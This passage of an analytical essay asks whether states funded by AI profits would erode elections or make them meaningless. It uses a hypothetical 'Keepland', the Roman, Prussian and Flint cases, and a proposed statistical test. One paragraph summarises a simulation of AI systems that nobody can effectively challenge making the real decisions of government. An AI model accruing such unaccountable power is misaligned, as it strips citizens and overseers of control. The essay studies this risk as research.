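Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right about states funded by AI profits, such a state wouldn't necessarily abolish elections at once. A government that depends on its people would do itself serious harm by taking away their rights. As that dependence weakened, the harm could shrink for years before any government tried to take those rights away.

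Suppose Keepland's government has lost an election and is deciding whether to leave. Ignoring the result would do it 50 points of harm through court rulings, party splits and foreign sanctions, and another 60 through strikes, unpaid taxes and police who refuse orders. Staying in office is worth 40 points to it in an ordinary year and 100 in a crisis, for example if its leaders expect to go to prison. The total harm is 110, so it leaves either way. Twenty years later, the harm from strikes, unpaid taxes and police refusals has fallen to 20, and the total to 70. The government still leaves in ordinary years, and Keepland's score stays high, but it would now stay in office during a crisis.

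So the dispute is mostly about the first cost. If courts and parties alone could make defiance cost 120, the fall in dependence would change nothing. But these institutions also rely on people. A court needs police to enforce its rulings, and soldiers who were reluctant to enforce martial law helped South Korea's parliament end it in 2024.

In another version of the argument, everyone still respects election results, but elections come to decide very little. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a future in which people still vote and parliaments still pass budgets, while AI systems that nobody can effectively challenge make the real decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity to govern passes a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some safeguards. Sahoo chose the equations and used no data from any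 real government, so the numbers illustrate the idea but aren't evidence for it.

The three positions predict different things:

| | Votes are enough | Rights become cheaper to withdraw | Elections decide less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index scores in calm years | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Index scores after a crisis | Fall no more often than before | Fall more often | Fall no more often than before |
| Popular policies the government dislikes | Adopted as often as before | Adopted as often, until a crisis | Adopted less often |
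| AI-drafted rules after a change of party | The new government rewrites those it opposed | The same | Most survive unchanged |

All three predict flat scores in calm years, so Keepland's steady score doesn't favor any of them. The last row may be the easiest to check soon, because governments keep drafts and final texts. Researchers could compare how much a new government changes the rules it campaigned against, with and without AI drafting.

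### Institutions that kept their form

The Roman Senate is the classic case of a body that survived after losing its power. In 27 BC Augustus formally handed control of the state back to the Senate and people. In his own account, the *Res Gestae*, he claimed that he then had more influence than anyone but no more official power than his colleagues in each office. The Senate kept meeting, and Rome kept electing magistrates every year. But Augustus governed the provinces where most of the legions were stationed, and by the end of his rule he had appointed the commanders of all but one legion. He also put 170 million sesterces of his own money into a treasury that paid soldiers when they retired.

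The clearest test came 67 years later, in AD 41, when officers murdered the emperor Caligula and senators debated restoring the Republic, according to the historian Josephus. The Praetorian Guard had meanwhile chosen Claudius. The troops who had sided with the Senate soon deserted it, and it accepted Claudius within about a day. The Senate had kept its meetings and titles, but soldiers no longer depended on it for pay or orders.

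Prussia's parliament lost its power over money in the 1860s. The constitution required its consent to the budget, and from 1862 the elected lower house refused to fund the king's army reforms. Otto von Bismarck, the new minister-president, kept collecting taxes under existing laws and spent the money without an approved budget for four years. Voters elected another large opposition majority in 1863, which made no difference. Fritz Stern describes in *Gold and Iron* (1977) how the government also raised money by selling its rights in a railway company, which helped pay for war with Austria. After Prussia won, the house voted 230 to 75 to approve the past spending.

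The deputies had the legal right to refuse the government money but couldn't stop it from receiving the money anyway. V-Dem's experts could record Bismarck's conduct under a question about whether the executive respects the constitution. V-Dem's question about whether a legislature controls resources wouldn't help, because it covers only the legislature's own running costs and its members' benefits.

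Flint, Michigan, is a smaller case than Rome or Prussia, but unlike them it was in a democracy whose voters could remove their rulers. From 2011 the state put emergency managers in charge of the city's finances, while residents still elected a mayor and council. In March 2015, amid alarm about the water supply, the council voted 7 to 1 to return to Detroit's water. The emergency manager refused. The city switched back that October, after doctors had found raised lead levels in children's blood. V-Dem records whether unelected officials can overrule elected local governments, but this goes into the participatory index, and one city would hardly affect a national score.

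In each of these cases, somebody took the power on purpose: Augustus after a civil war, Bismarck on behalf of his king, and Michigan through a state law. The cases show that an elected or deliberative body can continue for years without control of money or soldiers, but not that it can lose that control without anyone taking it. There is no good historical example of such a loss in a mature democracy.

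### Testing whether dependence falls first

If dependence protects rights, falls in dependence should come before falls in democracy scores. The simplest test would compare the two series and look for a delay. But if Keepland's rights are at risk only in a crisis, an average over calm years would hide the effect. A better test would estimate the chance that a decline begins in country $c$ in year $t$:

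$$\Pr(\text{decline begins}) = \Lambda\left(\alpha + \beta D_{c,t-k} + \gamma S_{c,t} + \delta\, D_{c,t-k}\, S_{c,t} + \text{controls}\right)$$

Here $D_{c,t-k}$ is labor-tied revenue $k$ years earlier, and $S_{c,t}$ is 1 in a crisis year and 0 otherwise, where a crisis is an event such as a deep recession or a disputed election. The function $\Lambda$ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If dependence protects people mainly in a crisis, $\delta$ should be negative. If votes alone are enough to protect them, $\beta$ and $\delta$ should be close to zero.

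Researchers would repeat the estimate for every delay from 1 to 20 years. A reasonable first guess is 5 to 15 years, because democracy scores were still rising 15 years after oil production peaked, although that change went in the opposite direction. They should also check whether the score falls first, since a leader who has already weakened the courts may find it easier to change who pays tax.

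Most of the data exist. The OECD and UNU-WIDER datasets cover revenue, though not wage taxes separately. The World Bank publishes the size of armed forces, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime collects police numbers. V-Dem provides yearly scores and, in a separate file, individual experts' ratings on 273 indicators. The individual ratings could show whether a few experts lower theirs before the average falls. There is no comparable series on how often officials adopt AI drafts unchanged, so somebody would have to start one now.

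Hindsight could distort the delay because, as Coppedge and colleagues note, V-Dem invites returning experts to revise their earlier ratings. After a democracy collapses, experts may decide that it was already in trouble and lower their ratings for the preceding years. The score would then seem to have fallen earlier than it originally did, and dependence would seem to give less warning. Using the scores that V-Dem first published would avoid this, although comparing releases causes other problems.

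The larger difficulty is that there are too few cases. Suppose researchers found 240 crises in democracies, half where dependence was high and half where it was low, and a decline followed 10 percent of the crises in the high group and 20 percent in the low group. The difference would be about 2.2 standard errors, just enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard. But few democracies have ever had low labor-tied revenue. With 30 crises in the low group and 210 in the high group, the same difference would be only 1.3 standard errors.

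The US liberal score fell sharply in 2025, even though the federal government still got most of its revenue from labor. This is some evidence against the view that a government's dependence on its citizens' labor is the main protection, though that dependence may still make the fall easier to reverse. The test should therefore include how long countries take to recover as well as whether they decline.
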